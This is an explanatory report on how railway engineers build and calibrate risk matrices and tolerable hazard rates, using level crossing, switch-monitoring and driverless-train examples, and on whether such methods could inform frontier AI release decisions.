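# Railway risk matrices and frontier AI release decisions: setting severity and likelihood bins when the reference points disagree

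## Accepting a hazard before any accident has happened

A risk matrix is a table that classes harms by severity on one axis and events by likelihood on the other. The cell where the two classes meet determines whether the risk is judged acceptable. Railway engineers use these tables when they design signalling, trains and level crossings, because they must decide, before anyone has seen a piece of equipment fail, how rarely it may fail dangerously. Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, face a similar decision before each release, because they must judge harms that the new model has not yet caused and may never cause. Whether a risk matrix would help them is an open question that depends on what railway engineers actually do when they accept a hazard.

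### A level crossing that fails to close

At an automatic level crossing, an approaching train trips a detector on the track. A controller switches on the lights that warn road users, waits for confirmation that they are on, and then lights a signal further up the line to show the train driver that the crossing is protected. If that signal stays dark, the driver has to stop at the crossing. *Guide for the application of the CSM design targets (CSM-DT)* (Jovicic, 2017), produced for the European Union Agency for Railways, presents a simplified crossing of this kind. Engineers have used the example since 1997 to check the concepts in a European signalling standard. The example crossing has only warning lights, while some real ones also have arms that come down across the road. Either kind "closes" when it warns road users off the track.

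Suppose a train approaches a crossing, the road lights stay dark, and the signal up the line wrongly shows the train driver that the crossing is protected. This situation is the hazard, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) defines as a condition that could lead to an accident, in this case a collision between the train and a car. A broken track detector is only a possible cause of the hazard, because the signal would normally stay dark and the train driver would stop. Analysts therefore define the hazard at the system's boundary, as the failure of the whole crossing to protect the public, and deal with faults inside the equipment separately.

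A barrier is anything that keeps a hazard from turning into an accident or limits the harm. (Road users also call the arms barriers, which is why they are called "arms" above.) The example in Jovicic does not count an alert motorist who looks along the line as a barrier, because the motorist and the train driver both trust the automation, neither has experience of such a rare failure, and they would avoid an accident only by luck.

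Severity is the amount of harm an accident does, and frequency is how often something happens over a stated exposure, such as an operating hour or a year. Risk combines the two, and RSSB, the British rail industry's safety and standards body, calculates it by multiplying them. This puts rare but potentially very severe events, such as passenger train derailments, on the same scale as common and mostly mild ones, such as slips and falls in stations.

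For the crossing, the severity estimate comes from collisions that mostly had nothing to do with faulty equipment. In 2012 the EU's 27 members and Croatia reported 373 level crossing accidents and 372 deaths, or about one death per accident. A train hits a car just as hard whatever put the car on the track, so engineers can use accidents with other causes to estimate the severity of a failure that has never occurred. The agency cautions that protection at crossings varies between countries, and that each has to check the assumption against its own experience.

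British railways measure deaths and injuries on one scale, called fatalities and weighted injuries (FWI). RSSB's *GB mainline railway* equates one death with 8 "specified" injuries to staff (such as most fractures and amputations), 40 injuries that send a passenger or member of the public to hospital, or 1,000 lesser injuries. A collision that kills one motorist and puts another in hospital therefore scores 1.025 FWI (own calculation). The weights are a convention. The industry changed them on 21 January 2021, according to RSSB's *Evaluating Safety through Fatalities Weighted Injuries* (2021), and the EU uses a different measure, defined in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Fatalities and weighted serious injuries (FWSIs)*, which counts every serious injury as a tenth of a death.

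### Deciding in advance

Accepting the crossing's hazard a priori means deciding from analysis, before the crossing opens, that its risk is low enough to need no immediate further reduction. It doesn't guarantee that no collision will occur. The European Commission gives this decision to the "proposer", the railway company, manufacturer or other party that wants to change the railway. For a significant change, the proposer must identify all reasonably foreseeable hazards, enter them in a hazard record, and show before acceptance that the system meets the safety requirements that follow from them.

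An independent assessment body checks both the process and its results. The proposer may disagree with that body, giving reasons in writing. The proposer then declares in writing that all identified hazards and their risks are controlled to an acceptable level. This declaration cannot cover a hazard that everybody overlooked. If a new hazard turns up during the demonstration, the proposer has to reassess. The hazard record stays in use after the crossing opens.

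A numerical acceptance criterion is usually a tolerable hazard rate (THR), the highest frequency of the hazard that the railway will accept, mostly stated per operating hour. The example crossing has a THR of 10⁻⁷ per hour, taken from EU-wide design targets. A crossing that just met this rate would fail to protect the public about once in 1,140 years of continuous operation, but 10,000 such crossings would produce the hazard nearly nine times a year (own calculation). Accepting a hazard in advance can therefore mean accepting that it will soon occur somewhere.

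A rate suits random hardware faults better than software. A programming error is a systematic failure, which recurs whenever the same conditions do, and engineers cannot derive a rate for it from how fast parts wear out. Railway standards cover both kinds of failure with the safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 that pairs a band of hazard rates with a matching rigour in development and quality control. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) lists the bands, each a factor of ten wide, from SIL 4 for rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ per hour and function to SIL 1 for rates between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. The crossing's rate of 10⁻⁷ is the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. Jovicic's example assigns SIL 3 to a crossing built as a single function, which is sensible because the true rate must not exceed 10⁻⁷.

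EN 50126, the standard that organises this work, sets out how to specify and demonstrate the reliability, availability, maintainability and safety of a railway system over its whole life. It provides a process but no targets. The contents list in Standards.ie's *EN 50126-1:2017* (2017) places the calibration of risk matrices in an informative annex, which is guidance and not binding. A railway can follow EN 50126 and still have to justify for itself where it draws the line between tolerable and intolerable risk.

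### Three routes to acceptance

*Practical Examples on CSM-RA* (Castellani, 2017), from a training course for the French railway SNCF, describes how European railways used to validate their own changes, each with its own documents and numerical criteria. The EU introduced a common method so that a safety demonstration made in one country would also be valid in the others. The method still gives the proposer three ways to show that a risk is acceptable.

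One way to accept a hazard is to follow a code of practice, a written set of rules, drawn from earlier engineers' experience, that controls the hazard when applied correctly. The code must be relevant to the hazard and widely recognised in the railway field. If it is not widely recognised, the proposer must justify it to the assessment body. If the code meets these conditions, the risk counts as acceptable without a fresh estimate or further analysis.

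Another way to accept a hazard is to compare the new system with a reference system already in use. The reference must have proved acceptably safe in service and must still qualify for approval today. It must also have similar functions and interfaces, and work under similar operational and environmental conditions. A proposer whose crossing differs from the reference has to show that it is at least as safe, or find additional safety measures for the differences.

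The remaining route is explicit risk estimation, which is where the matrix is used. In Castellani's flowchart, the analyst identifies the scenarios and their safety measures, estimates frequency and severity, combines them into a risk, and compares the result with a criterion. A matrix handles the last two steps together, because each pairing of a severity class with a frequency class has a cell that already records the result of the comparison. The estimates may be numerical, verbal or both. The European Commission requires the method to reflect the system correctly and to give results robust enough that minor changes in the assumptions do not lead to significantly different requirements. A matrix with sharp class boundaries does not automatically meet the second condition, because a small revision can move an estimate near a boundary into a different class.

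The regulation lists the routes in no order of priority. Jovicic stresses that the proposer may choose any of them or combine them, and that the assessment body may not impose one. The routes can also be used to check each other. For the crossing, applying the EU design target directly gives 10⁻⁷ per hour, and a German code of practice gives 3 × 10⁻⁸. The third check uses existing German crossings as the reference system. Their requirements rest on a risk matrix, which leads to a figure comparable to the code's, so a matrix can also enter an assessment through the reference system. Jovicic concludes that the three results are similar. The highest is more than three times the lowest, but engineers who grade hazard rates in steps of ten can reasonably treat them as agreeing.

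### The decision to release a frontier model

A developer with a newly trained frontier model can release it, delay it, restrict who may use it, or add safeguards first. Much of the evidence at that point comes from tests of what the model can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers most often decide what is acceptable using capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger specific safeguards once a model reaches them. A developer could set a threshold at the skill needed to help a novice produce a dangerous pathogen, and commit to stronger protection, or to no release, for any model beyond it. The threshold is a proxy for risk because it shows only that a model makes a harm possible. How often the harm would follow, and how bad it would be, also depend on who wants to misuse the model and what else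 stands in their way. Railway engineers face a similar gap when they know that a crossing's lights can fail but don't know the failure rate or how severe a collision would be.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some AI developers include basic risk matrices in their safety frameworks, but companies often set their risk tolerance implicitly, through policy and practice. When the tolerance is implicit, outsiders cannot check why a boundary in a matrix was set where it is.

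The two railway routes that avoid explicit risk estimation, following a code of practice and comparing with a reference system, look hard to apply to frontier AI. Most AI-specific risk standards predate frontier models and address narrower systems, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, so a widely recognised code of practice is largely missing. Comparison is more common. Many developers judge a new model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a baseline, which may be their own previous model or a competitor's. But a recent model with different abilities and users would hardly meet the railway test for a reference system, and if the baseline rises with every release, total risk can grow without any single comparison showing it. Developers are therefore left with estimating the risk explicitly, with or without a matrix.

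Literature searches found no published work that applies a railway risk matrix to frontier AI release decisions, though some proposals adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation. In the closest railway work, Lefebvre Renard and colleagues at the train maker Alstom examine what AI would need before railways could trust it with safety functions. They report that railways currently use AI only where safety does not depend on it, and that the typical accuracy target for models is 80 to 99%. Even at one judgement an hour, 99% accuracy means an average of one error every hundred hours, which is 100,000 times the crossing's THR (own calculation), though not every error is a hazard. Any argument for applying the matrix to AI releases therefore has to combine the railway and AI literatures, and the calculations marked as own come from neither.

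Applying this method to an AI model would require several things that the crossing already has. The crossing has a clear boundary at which to define the hazard, while a frontier model's boundary is less clear because other companies adapt the model and build it into products its developer never sees. Exposure at the crossing is measured in operating hours, but for a model it might mean hours, queries, users or years, and the choice changes every frequency in the table. The crossing's severity class is based on hundreds of real collisions a year, and no such record exists for the gravest harms that people fear from AI. Somebody would also have to produce anchor points, which are pairs of severity and frequency that society already tolerates, and say what to do when they contradict one another. Finally, the developer would have to assess the hazards together, because if one makes another more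 likely or more severe, each could seem tolerable on its own while the model's combined risk is not.

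## How a railway risk matrix is built and used

The Risk Score Matrix is a method for deriving the tolerable hazard rate of railway equipment from the severity of the accident the equipment should prevent. Jens Braband, an engineer at Siemens, developed it in two papers. *On the Justification of a Risk Matrix for Technical Systems* (Braband, 2011) derived a standard matrix for European railways, and *Rapid Risk Assessment of Technical Systems in Railway Automation* (Braband, 2012) combined a matrix of this kind with a set of scores for barriers. The German pre-standard DIN VDE V 0831-103 contains a later version, which has counted as recognised engineering practice in Germany since 2014.

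The method is semi-quantitative: it uses classes tied to numerical ranges instead of exact estimates. Braband takes this approach because full quantitative risk analyses take railways a long time, and the quicker methods often lack any justification, so nobody knows whether to trust their results. The Risk Score Matrix is meant to be quick to use and still let a critic check how it was designed.

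### Severity classes

An analyst starts with one function of a technical system, such as monitoring a level crossing, and works out what accident could follow if that function failed. The accident falls into one of five classes, which Braband defines both in words and in fatalities and weighted injuries (FWI).

| Class | Accident | FWI range | Typical FWI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E | Multiple fatalities | 2 or more | 5 |
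| D | Single fatality or multiple serious injuries | 0.2 to 2 | 1 |
| C | Single serious injury or multiple light injuries | 0.02 to 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | Single light injury | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.01 |
| A | (none given) | below 0.01 | (none given) |

Classes C and D each span a factor of ten. Class E has no upper limit, so a derailment that kills five people and one that kills two hundred lead to the same requirement. Class A leads to no particular safety requirement.

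The wording and the FWI score can put the same outcome in different classes, because the score depends on how a country weights injuries. Under the current British weights, 1,000 lesser injuries equal one death, so a single lesser injury scores 0.001 and falls in class A, although the wording "single light injury" would put it in class B (own calculation). An analyst therefore has to decide which definition to use before assigning classes.

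Severity in this table means the severity of a typical accident, by which Braband means one that is worse than the average but short of the worst case. A car on a crossing can derail a full passenger train, and most signalling failures could conceivably end as badly. If analysts classed hazards by their worst outcomes, nearly all would go into class E, and the matrix would no longer help anyone decide which functions need the most care.

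The average has a different weakness. Braband warns that railway accident statistics are often highly skewed, so a few terrible accidents can dominate them. Suppose that 99 of 100 crossing collisions killed one person each and the other derailed a train and killed 50. The average is about 1.5 deaths, which is class D. With three such derailments among the 100 collisions, the average would be about 2.5 deaths and the crossing would move to class E, although the typical collision had not changed (own calculation). Using the typical outcome gives a steadier class, but the requirement then ignores the rare derailment. Ignoring it matters little in the first case, where it accounts for a third of the deaths, but matters a great deal for a hazard whose harm comes almost entirely from rare extremes.

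### Hazard rates and the boundary

The other axis lists hazard rates per operating hour, from 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻⁹. Each step divides the rate by √10, or about 3.16, which the printed table rounds to 3. Two steps make a factor of ten, the width of one safety integrity level (SIL). The rates are for failures of the function, not accidents. According to Braband, a common problem with such tables is uncertainty about whether they count failures or accidents.

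| Hazard rate per hour | B | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁵ | *intolerable* | *intolerable* | intolerable | intolerable |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | *intolerable* | *intolerable* | intolerable | intolerable |
| 10⁻⁶ | *target* | *intolerable* | intolerable | intolerable |
| 3 × 10⁻⁷ | *tolerable* | *intolerable* | intolerable | intolerable |
| 10⁻⁷ | *tolerable* | *target* | intolerable | intolerable |
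| 3 × 10⁻⁸ | *tolerable* | *tolerable* | intolerable | intolerable |
| 10⁻⁸ | *tolerable* | *tolerable* | target | intolerable |
| 3 × 10⁻⁹ | *tolerable* | *tolerable* | tolerable | intolerable |
| 10⁻⁹ | *tolerable* | *tolerable* | tolerable | target |

The analyst picks the column for the accident's class and reads off the target, which lies on the boundary between tolerable and intolerable rates. The targets for D and E come from Braband's worked examples. The entries in italics are this report's own extrapolation, which assumes that the tolerated harm per hour is the same in classes B and C as in class D.

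The target for class E matches an EU legal criterion for failures that can lead directly to a catastrophe. From class D to class E, the typical severity rises fivefold and the target falls tenfold, so the tolerable expected harm per hour halves (own calculation). Braband describes this as slight risk aversion at the higher severities.

### Scores for barriers

Used alone, the matrix treats every failure as if it led straight to the accident. Braband corrects for this by giving points when a person, an independent technical system or an operational barrier could still prevent the accident. A function also gets points for low demand, which means the railway seldom needs it at the moment it has failed. Each point relaxes the target by one row of the matrix, a factor of √10, so two points relax it by a factor of ten.

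The points can be added because they are logarithms. If one barrier stops nine accidents in ten and a second, independent barrier stops nine in ten of the rest, one accident in a hundred remains. Each barrier is worth two points on this scale, so together they are worth four. Risk priority numbers, another common scoring scheme in engineering, multiply ranks instead. Braband criticises them because scenarios with the same number can differ in risk by orders of magnitude. For example, if each step in rank is a factor of ten, a severity rank of 2 with a frequency rank of 6 means ten times the risk of a severity rank of 3 with a frequency rank of 4, yet both products are 12 (own calculation).

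A barrier counts only if the organisation that runs the railway controls it and monitors it in service. Barriers that are likely to fail together earn fewer points than the sum of their individual scores.

Human action has the most detailed score, which is the sum of points for the task, the working environment and the level of stress. A well-practised, skill-based action scores 4 points, an action that follows trained rules scores 2, and one for which no rules or routines exist scores 0. Normal working conditions add 1 point, while bad light, noise, vibration or harsh weather adds none. A suitable workload adds another point, while too much or too little work adds none.

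A driver who performs a familiar action in good conditions with a comfortable workload therefore scores 6, which relaxes the target by a factor of 1,000. A dispatcher who applies a trained rule in a noisy room under time pressure scores 2, which relaxes it by a factor of 10 (own calculation). Braband allows any such score only if the people have proper training and enough experience, and their task does not set safety against another goal such as performance.

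The scores have an empirical basis, though an old one. Braband likens them to simple screening methods such as the one Albrecht Hinzen validated in his 1993 dissertation. That dissertation was long the standard German reference for human error on railways. Braband and four colleagues give an adapted version of Hinzen's figures in a paper in *Scientific Railway Signalling Symposium 2023*, edited by Oetting and Milius (2023). Undoing the adaptation gives error probabilities of 1 in 1,000 for skill-based tasks, 1 in 100 for rule-based tasks and 1 in 10 for tasks without rules, all under good conditions. Scores of 6, 4 and 2 correspond to exactly these figures (own calculation). They also note that Hinzen's data are several decades old and rest on a method from the nuclear industry, so the match does not show how often railway workers make errors today.

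Braband presents the human scores as cautious order-of-magnitude estimates that cannot replace a proper study of how people work with the equipment. Where the tables do not fit, the analyst can take the target from the matrix without counting any barriers, then assess the barriers separately, for example with a fault tree. A fault tree is a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

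### A switch and a level crossing

Braband's first example is a system that monitors a railway switch, the movable track that sends a train one way or the other. The hazard is that the system reports the wrong position, so a train runs over a switch set in the wrong direction. When passenger trains run at high speed, the typical accident kills several people. This is class E, and the target is 10⁻⁹ per operating hour for each switch.

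Two circumstances make an accident less likely than the failure. At low speed, people may be able to intervene, and there is about a 50% chance that the switch is not set to the branching track. Braband gives the two together 1 point, which relaxes the target to 3 × 10⁻⁹. The 50% chance alone would be worth about 0.6 of a point, which leaves about 0.4 for human intervention (own calculation).

The second example is the level crossing, where the typical accident is a collision in class D. The matrix gives a target of 10⁻⁸ per operating hour for each crossing. Braband considers 1 point for the chance that a road user notices the train in time, especially if it is slow or the view is good. But this mitigation is not independent of the severity estimate, so giving full credit for both could count the same benefit twice. Braband also notes that German rules forbid crossings on high-speed lines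 and that railways often avoid them where traffic is dense. The final score is 1 point, which raises the target to 3 × 10⁻⁸, or one failure in about 3,800 years of continuous operation (own calculation).

This is the figure the German code of practice gives for crossings, and it is about a third of the EU design target. The agreement supports the size of the number more than the reasoning behind it. Braband allows some credit for an alert road user, while the EU guide's version of the crossing allows none. A road user also hardly meets Braband's own conditions for a barrier, since the railway neither trains nor controls motorists. An analyst who refused the credit could still reach 1 point through the limits on speed and traffic, or could stay at 10⁻⁸. Semi-quantitative scoring still requires this sort of judgement, but it limits the effect to one row and leaves a record that others can dispute.

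The analysis produces a rate, and the assumptions behind the score can become "safety-related application rules". The railway must follow these rules when it uses the equipment, because the risk is accepted only under those conditions. For example, if a relaxed target for switch monitoring depends on low speeds, the railway has to keep speeds low there.

### What makes a matrix trustworthy

German engineers wrote another pre-standard, DIN V VDE V 0831-101, to separate sound methods from arbitrary ones. It sets 28 requirements for semi-quantitative risk analysis in railway signalling. Six concern how analysts apply a method. For example, they must identify hazards systematically and justify their choice of parameters and scenarios. The other 22 concern how a designer builds the method.

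The designer has to state the method's scope, its reference units and the system level it applies to, because each can change the answer. Braband's targets apply per hour and per switch, so a station with 100 switches that all just met 3 × 10⁻⁹ would have one wrong report in about 380 years (own calculation). The system level matters even more. If an analyst divided the crossing into ten subfunctions and gave each the class D target of 10⁻⁸, the whole crossing could fail at 10⁻⁷ and the paperwork would still look correct (own calculation). Braband avoids this by applying the matrix to a standard list of functions at one level of detail. As far as possible, a single subsystem should carry out each function.

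Estimates must be conservative, so that doubtful cases lead to a stricter requirement. The classes must also be fine enough for the decision. Steps of √10 suit signalling because two steps make exactly one SIL. Much coarser classes could not separate neighbouring SILs, and much finer ones would imply more precision than the estimates have.

Calibration means tying the boundary to a level of risk that has already been accepted. For the Risk Score Matrix, that level is the EU criterion in class E. *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (2017) describes an uncalibrated method in a draft international standard for industrial IT security, which failed its vote. The method multiplied a likelihood score by an impact score, treated a product of 4 as tolerable "without any justification", and divided every other result by 4 to find how much protection a system needed.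 The arithmetic was consistent, but nobody could say what a risk of 4 meant or who had accepted it.

A method must also be monotonic, so that a higher risk never leads to a weaker requirement, and small changes in the inputs must produce only small changes in the output. Braband concludes that the Risk Score Matrix meets both conditions. This is clearly true of barrier scores, where one point moves the target by one row. Severity is less smooth, since revising an estimate from 1.9 to 2.0 FWI moves an accident from D to E and tightens the target by two rows, a factor of ten (own calculation).

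VDE (2011), the German electrical engineering association's edition of the requirements, prints the Risk Score Matrix in an annex as an example, so the method appears in the same document as the requirements used to check it. Braband, who designed the method, argues from its construction that it meets the requirements, but for reasons of space outlines only the main arguments. Braband also argues that different analysts should reach consistent results, and that an analyst who knows the system needs only one day of training, but reports no trial in which several people rated the same hazards. The requirements make a matrix open to inspection, but only such a trial could show whether two teams would class the same failure alike.

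The current edition of the pre-standard, VDE (2022), covers only functions for which engineers can determine a SIL and a tolerable hazard rate, and it excludes security. *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* says it seems to be a fallacy to quantify risk reduction for IT security the way safety engineers do. Awarding points for barriers assumes that failures arrive at some rate regardless of the barrier, whereas an attacker looks for the weakest barrier. Using the method to assess deliberate misuse of AI would therefore go beyond what its designers claim for it.

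### A required rate or a verdict

Braband's matrix takes a severity and returns the failure rate that the equipment must achieve, whereas many other matrices take a severity and a likelihood and return a verdict on the risk. The Federal Transit Administration's *Sample Safety Risk Assessment Matrices for Rail Transit Agencies* (2019) gives American metro and tram operators three examples of the second type. Using them is voluntary, and each operator may adapt them.

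The standard sample matrix has four severity classes and five likelihood classes, and each cell is rated High, Medium or Low. A High risk is unacceptable, and the operator must reduce or eliminate it. For a Medium risk, executive management decides whether to accept it with monitoring or demand further action. A Low risk is acceptable pending a management review. The matrix specifies who has the authority to accept a risk, while Braband's matrix leaves this to the surrounding approval process.

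Such a matrix can cover hazards that engineers could not specify as a failure rate. The Federal Transit Administration gives the example of a leaking roof that leaves puddles on a workshop floor. The most common consequence is a slip with a minor injury, the worst credible one is a broken arm or leg, and the worst possible one is a fatal blow to the head. The agency rates the minor injury Low and the broken limb Medium, so the hazard's rating depends on which consequence the operator picks. Braband's "typical bad outcome" is probably closest to the worst credible consequence.

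The samples also show how arbitrary verdicts can be when the bin boundaries have no external basis. The simple sample rates a hazard that kills one person per million operating hours as High, because any death is catastrophic and a rate of one in 60,000 to 1,800,000 hours is remote. The standard sample rates the same hazard as Low, because a single death is only serious and anything rarer than once in 180,000 hours is improbable. The hazard is therefore unacceptable under one sample and acceptable under the other (own comparison). Even identical labels can produce different ratings. The guide's introductory matrix rates a catastrophic but improbable consequence as Medium, while the standard sample rates it as Low. The guide encourages each operator to tailor the tables with its executives, which gives managers a stake in the result but no external reason to prefer one boundary to another.

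| | Risk Score Matrix | US standard sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analyst supplies | Severity and barriers | Severity and likelihood |
| Frequency refers to | Failure of one technical function | Harmful consequence for the operator |
| Rarest class | 10⁻⁹ per hour | Less than once in 180,000 hours |
| Result | Required failure rate | High, Medium or Low |
| Basis of the boundary | EU legal criterion | Operator's choice |

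An analyst can always get a verdict from a required rate by comparing it with the rate the equipment achieves, but an engineer can't tell from a verdict of "High" whether the equipment must become twice as reliable or a thousand times as reliable. However, a required rate is useful only to someone who can show that a product meets it, which is hard for a frontier AI developer whose evidence is mostly capability tests.

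### Applying the method to driverless trains

Germany has tried the Risk Score Matrix on a system that did not yet exist, and in that respect the problem resembles AI release. The German Centre for Rail Traffic Research commissioned the ATO-RISK project to derive risk acceptance criteria for automated trains on main lines. Main lines already have lower grades of automation, in which a train may drive itself most of the time but a driver stays on board and is responsible for safety. ATO-RISK dealt mainly with the two higher grades, one with no driver and the other with no operating staff at all.

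The team planned to list every function the automation would take over, identify how each could fail, and then choose one of the three European routes to acceptance. It would use the Risk Score Matrix only for functions not covered by a code of practice or a reference system. For those, it would determine the severity class, score the barriers and read off a required failure rate. The team chose a semi-quantitative method because Germany lacked the data to estimate the many parameters of a fully quantitative one. The version of the matrix in DIN VDE V 0831-103 also makes severity easier to judge, because analysts match a failure to typical kinds of accident. The matrix's designers checked the severity classes of these accidents against the accident database of Deutsche Bahn, the national railway.

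The final report, as summarised in the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research's *List of Reports* (2023), used all three routes. Codes of practice were more useful than one might expect for such new technology. The European fire standard for trains already has a category for automated trains without trained staff on board, so fire detection needed no new analysis. Rules written for driverless metros, which Nuremberg has operated since 2008, covered people on the track when a train enters a station at low speed, but trains passing through at full speed needed an explicit analysis.

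The treatment of people on open track is more debatable. According to the project paper in Oetting and Milius, the team assigned trespassers and suicides to the code-of-practice route because German law forbids unauthorised people to enter the railway. The team did an explicit risk analysis for children, disabled people and anyone who has slipped down a bank. The paper still recommends the best possible detection of trespassers, but the required failure rate does not depend on them. A ban establishes who is responsible for an accident, but it does not show how often people ignore the ban. An AI developer would be making the same choice if it treated its terms of use as sufficient control of misuse.

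Removing the driver also removes most of the human barriers that could earn points, and it raises the question of whether the machine would be as safe as the person it replaces. The team therefore estimated how often drivers err today, using Hinzen's method and a British one called RARA, and compared the results with the rates from the matrix. Assuming frequent human error is cautious when an analyst scores a driver as a barrier, because the equipment then gets less relief. But the same assumption is lenient when the driver's performance sets the standard for a machine, because it lets the machine fail more often. The team therefore halved Hinzen's error probabilities.

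For an obstacle that a driver can clearly recognise, the adjusted Hinzen method gave an error probability of 1 in 1,000, and RARA gave roughly 3 to 9 in 1,000. For objects that might or might not be obstacles, RARA gave probabilities of up to 1, and Hinzen's figures differed from RARA's by a factor of up to 100. The team attributed this difference to the Hinzen method's neglect of perception, as it mainly covers how people process information they have already noticed.

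The project paper nevertheless reports that the quantitative results agreed in order of magnitude in all cases, the accuracy the project had aimed for. TÜV Rheinland, a testing company, acted as validator and found no methodological deficiencies. This is decent support for the method, but the comparison with human drivers was possible only for functions that had gone through an explicit analysis, and the team that assessed the matrix included Braband, who developed it.

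For obstacle detection on driverless freight trains, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) expects official requirements to be no stricter than SIL 3, the same level as the example crossing in the EU guide, and reports that ATO-RISK confirmed this assessment. The requirement is the same whether engineers build the detector from relays or a neural network, but it is much harder to show that a neural network meets it. For AI-based perception, the project paper in Oetting and Milius calls for reliability thresholds set case by case, a more precise definition of the system, and a database of test cases that is demonstrably representative and covers every relevant situation.

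## What calibration fixes and what binning loses

### A line through the anchor points

An anchor point is a pair (S₀, f₀), where S₀ is a severity and f₀ is the highest frequency at which a regulator or a railway already tolerates harm of that severity. f₀ has to be expressed in the same terms as the frequencies in the matrix, so a figure for accidents per year across a whole network has to be converted before it can anchor a table of failures per hour of one switch.

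Anchor points are few, so calibration also needs a rule for the severities between and beyond them. The usual rule is a power law:

f(S) = C · S^(−α)

Here f(S) is the highest tolerable frequency at severity S, and C is its value at a severity of 1. The risk aversion exponent α sets how fast the tolerable frequency falls as severity rises. Taking logarithms gives log f = log C − α log S, a straight line with slope −α on logarithmic axes. Høj's *F-N Criterion lines* describes such limits by the same two numbers, the line's height at one death and its slope. When α is 1, frequency times severity is constant along the line, so an accident that kills ten people may happen at most a tenth as often as one that kills one. When α is 2, the limit is a hundredth as often.

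One anchor point and a chosen α fix the whole line, because C = f₀ · S₀^α. Two anchor points also fix α, which equals log(f₁/f₂) / log(S₂/S₁). A third point will lie on the line only by chance. If it doesn't, the analyst has to discount one of the points or give up the straight line.

In the Risk Score Matrix, the target is 10⁻⁸ per hour at a typical severity of 1 FWI and 10⁻⁹ at 5 FWI. The exponent is therefore log 10 / log 5, or about 1.43 (own calculation), which quantifies the "slight risk aversion" that Braband reports. Extending the line through these two points to 100 deaths gives a tolerable rate of 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour. If a regulator already tolerated such accidents at 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, the line would fall below that third anchor by a factor of seven.

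The value of 1.43 is less certain than it looks. Only the class E target rests on an external criterion; the class D target is part of the matrix's own design. The exponent also depends on taking 5 FWI as typical of class E. Measured between the lower edges of the two classes, 0.2 and 2 FWI, it is exactly 1. A risk-neutral line through the class D target would give 2 × 10⁻⁹ at 5 FWI. The matrix has no row for that value, and a designer who rounded to the next stricter row would also print 10⁻⁹. With this rounding, any exponent between about 0.72 and 1.43 leads to the same printed target (own calculations).

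### Whether large accidents should count for more

The case for an exponent above 1 starts from public reaction. *Safety Standards*, a TU Delft teaching text, notes that people may value the loss of 1,000 lives in one explosion differently from 1,000 separate deaths in traffic. The Dutch criterion for hazardous installations such as chemical plants uses an exponent of α = 2. It limits accidents with ten or more deaths to 10⁻⁵ a year per installation, and accidents with 100 or more to 10⁻⁷.

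A statistical argument also leads to α = 2. A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed limiting the expected number of deaths per year plus three times the standard deviation, which measures how much the yearly toll varies. For a rare accident that kills S people with yearly probability p, the expected toll is pS, but the standard deviation is close to S√p, which is much larger. The standard deviation stays constant only if p is proportional to 1/S². For example, an accident that kills one person with a yearly probability of 1 in 100 has a standard deviation of about 0.1, and an accident that kills ten must have a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 to match it (own calculation). Anyone who cares about the worst years as well as the average therefore has a reason to choose this exponent.

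The objection to giving large accidents extra weight is that it takes protection away from people who die in small ones. Under the power law, each death in an accident of severity S has a weight of S^(α−1). With α = 1.43, a death in a five-death accident counts twice as much as a death in a single-death accident. With α = 2, a death in a 100-death accident counts 100 times as much, so preventing one such accident is worth as much as preventing 10,000 single-death accidents (own calculation). Allocating a safety budget by this weighting could lead to many more deaths in total.

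British railways applied such a premium and later dropped it. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (2002), the industry body Railway Safety used £3.46 million per death prevented where an accident could kill several people or the risk was close to intolerable. The figure for road schemes was £1.14 million, at slightly earlier prices. The Health and Safety Executive, then the safety regulator, had stopped encouraging a higher figure for rail after research into what people would pay to reduce risks and expert evidence to the Ladbroke Grove train crash inquiry. A threefold premium corresponds to an exponent of about 1.48 if it applies at ten deaths, or 1.24 if it applies at 100 (own calculation).

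The evidence behind the change is disputed. Philip Thomas, an engineering professor at City University London, argues in *Biased statistic leads to less spending for severe railway accidents* (2014) that government advisers summarised a public survey with an index that gave too little weight to people who wanted more spent on large accidents. He would have used the plain average of the answers. If the criticism is right, the survey did not justify dropping the premium, but that does not mean a threefold premium was correct. RSSB's *Assessment of the Value for Preventing a Fatality (VPF) (T616 Report)* records that the industry adopted the road value for a single rail death and left the multiple-death case open. It also records that in 2005 RSSB commissioned further research on public priorities.

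*What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) objects to limit lines in general because they are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. Suppose, as an invented example, that accidents with n or more deaths may happen at most 10⁻³/n times a year. Plant A is exactly at the limit for every n up to 100, so it passes. Plant B can have only one kind of accident, which kills 100 people and happens 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ times a year, so it fails by 10%. Yet plant A kills nearly five times as many people a year on average, and it is still worse if each accident is weighted by the square of its deaths (own calculation). Evans and Verlander would instead minimise expected disutility, which is the sum of each accident's frequency times a weight for its harm. An advocate of risk aversion can accept this proposal and build the aversion into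 the weights. A risk matrix has the same weakness as a limit line, because it also tests each entry separately against a boundary.

### What the bins cost

Binning turns the calibrated line into a series of steps. The table compares the Risk Score Matrix's targets with the line of slope −1.43 through the matrix's two typical severities (own calculation).

| Severity (FWI) | Line, per hour | Matrix, per hour | Matrix compared with line |
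| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ | 10 times stricter |
| 1 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | equal |
| 1.9 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 times laxer |
| 2 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 3.7 times stricter |
| 5 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | equal |
| 50 | 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻⁹ | 27 times laxer |

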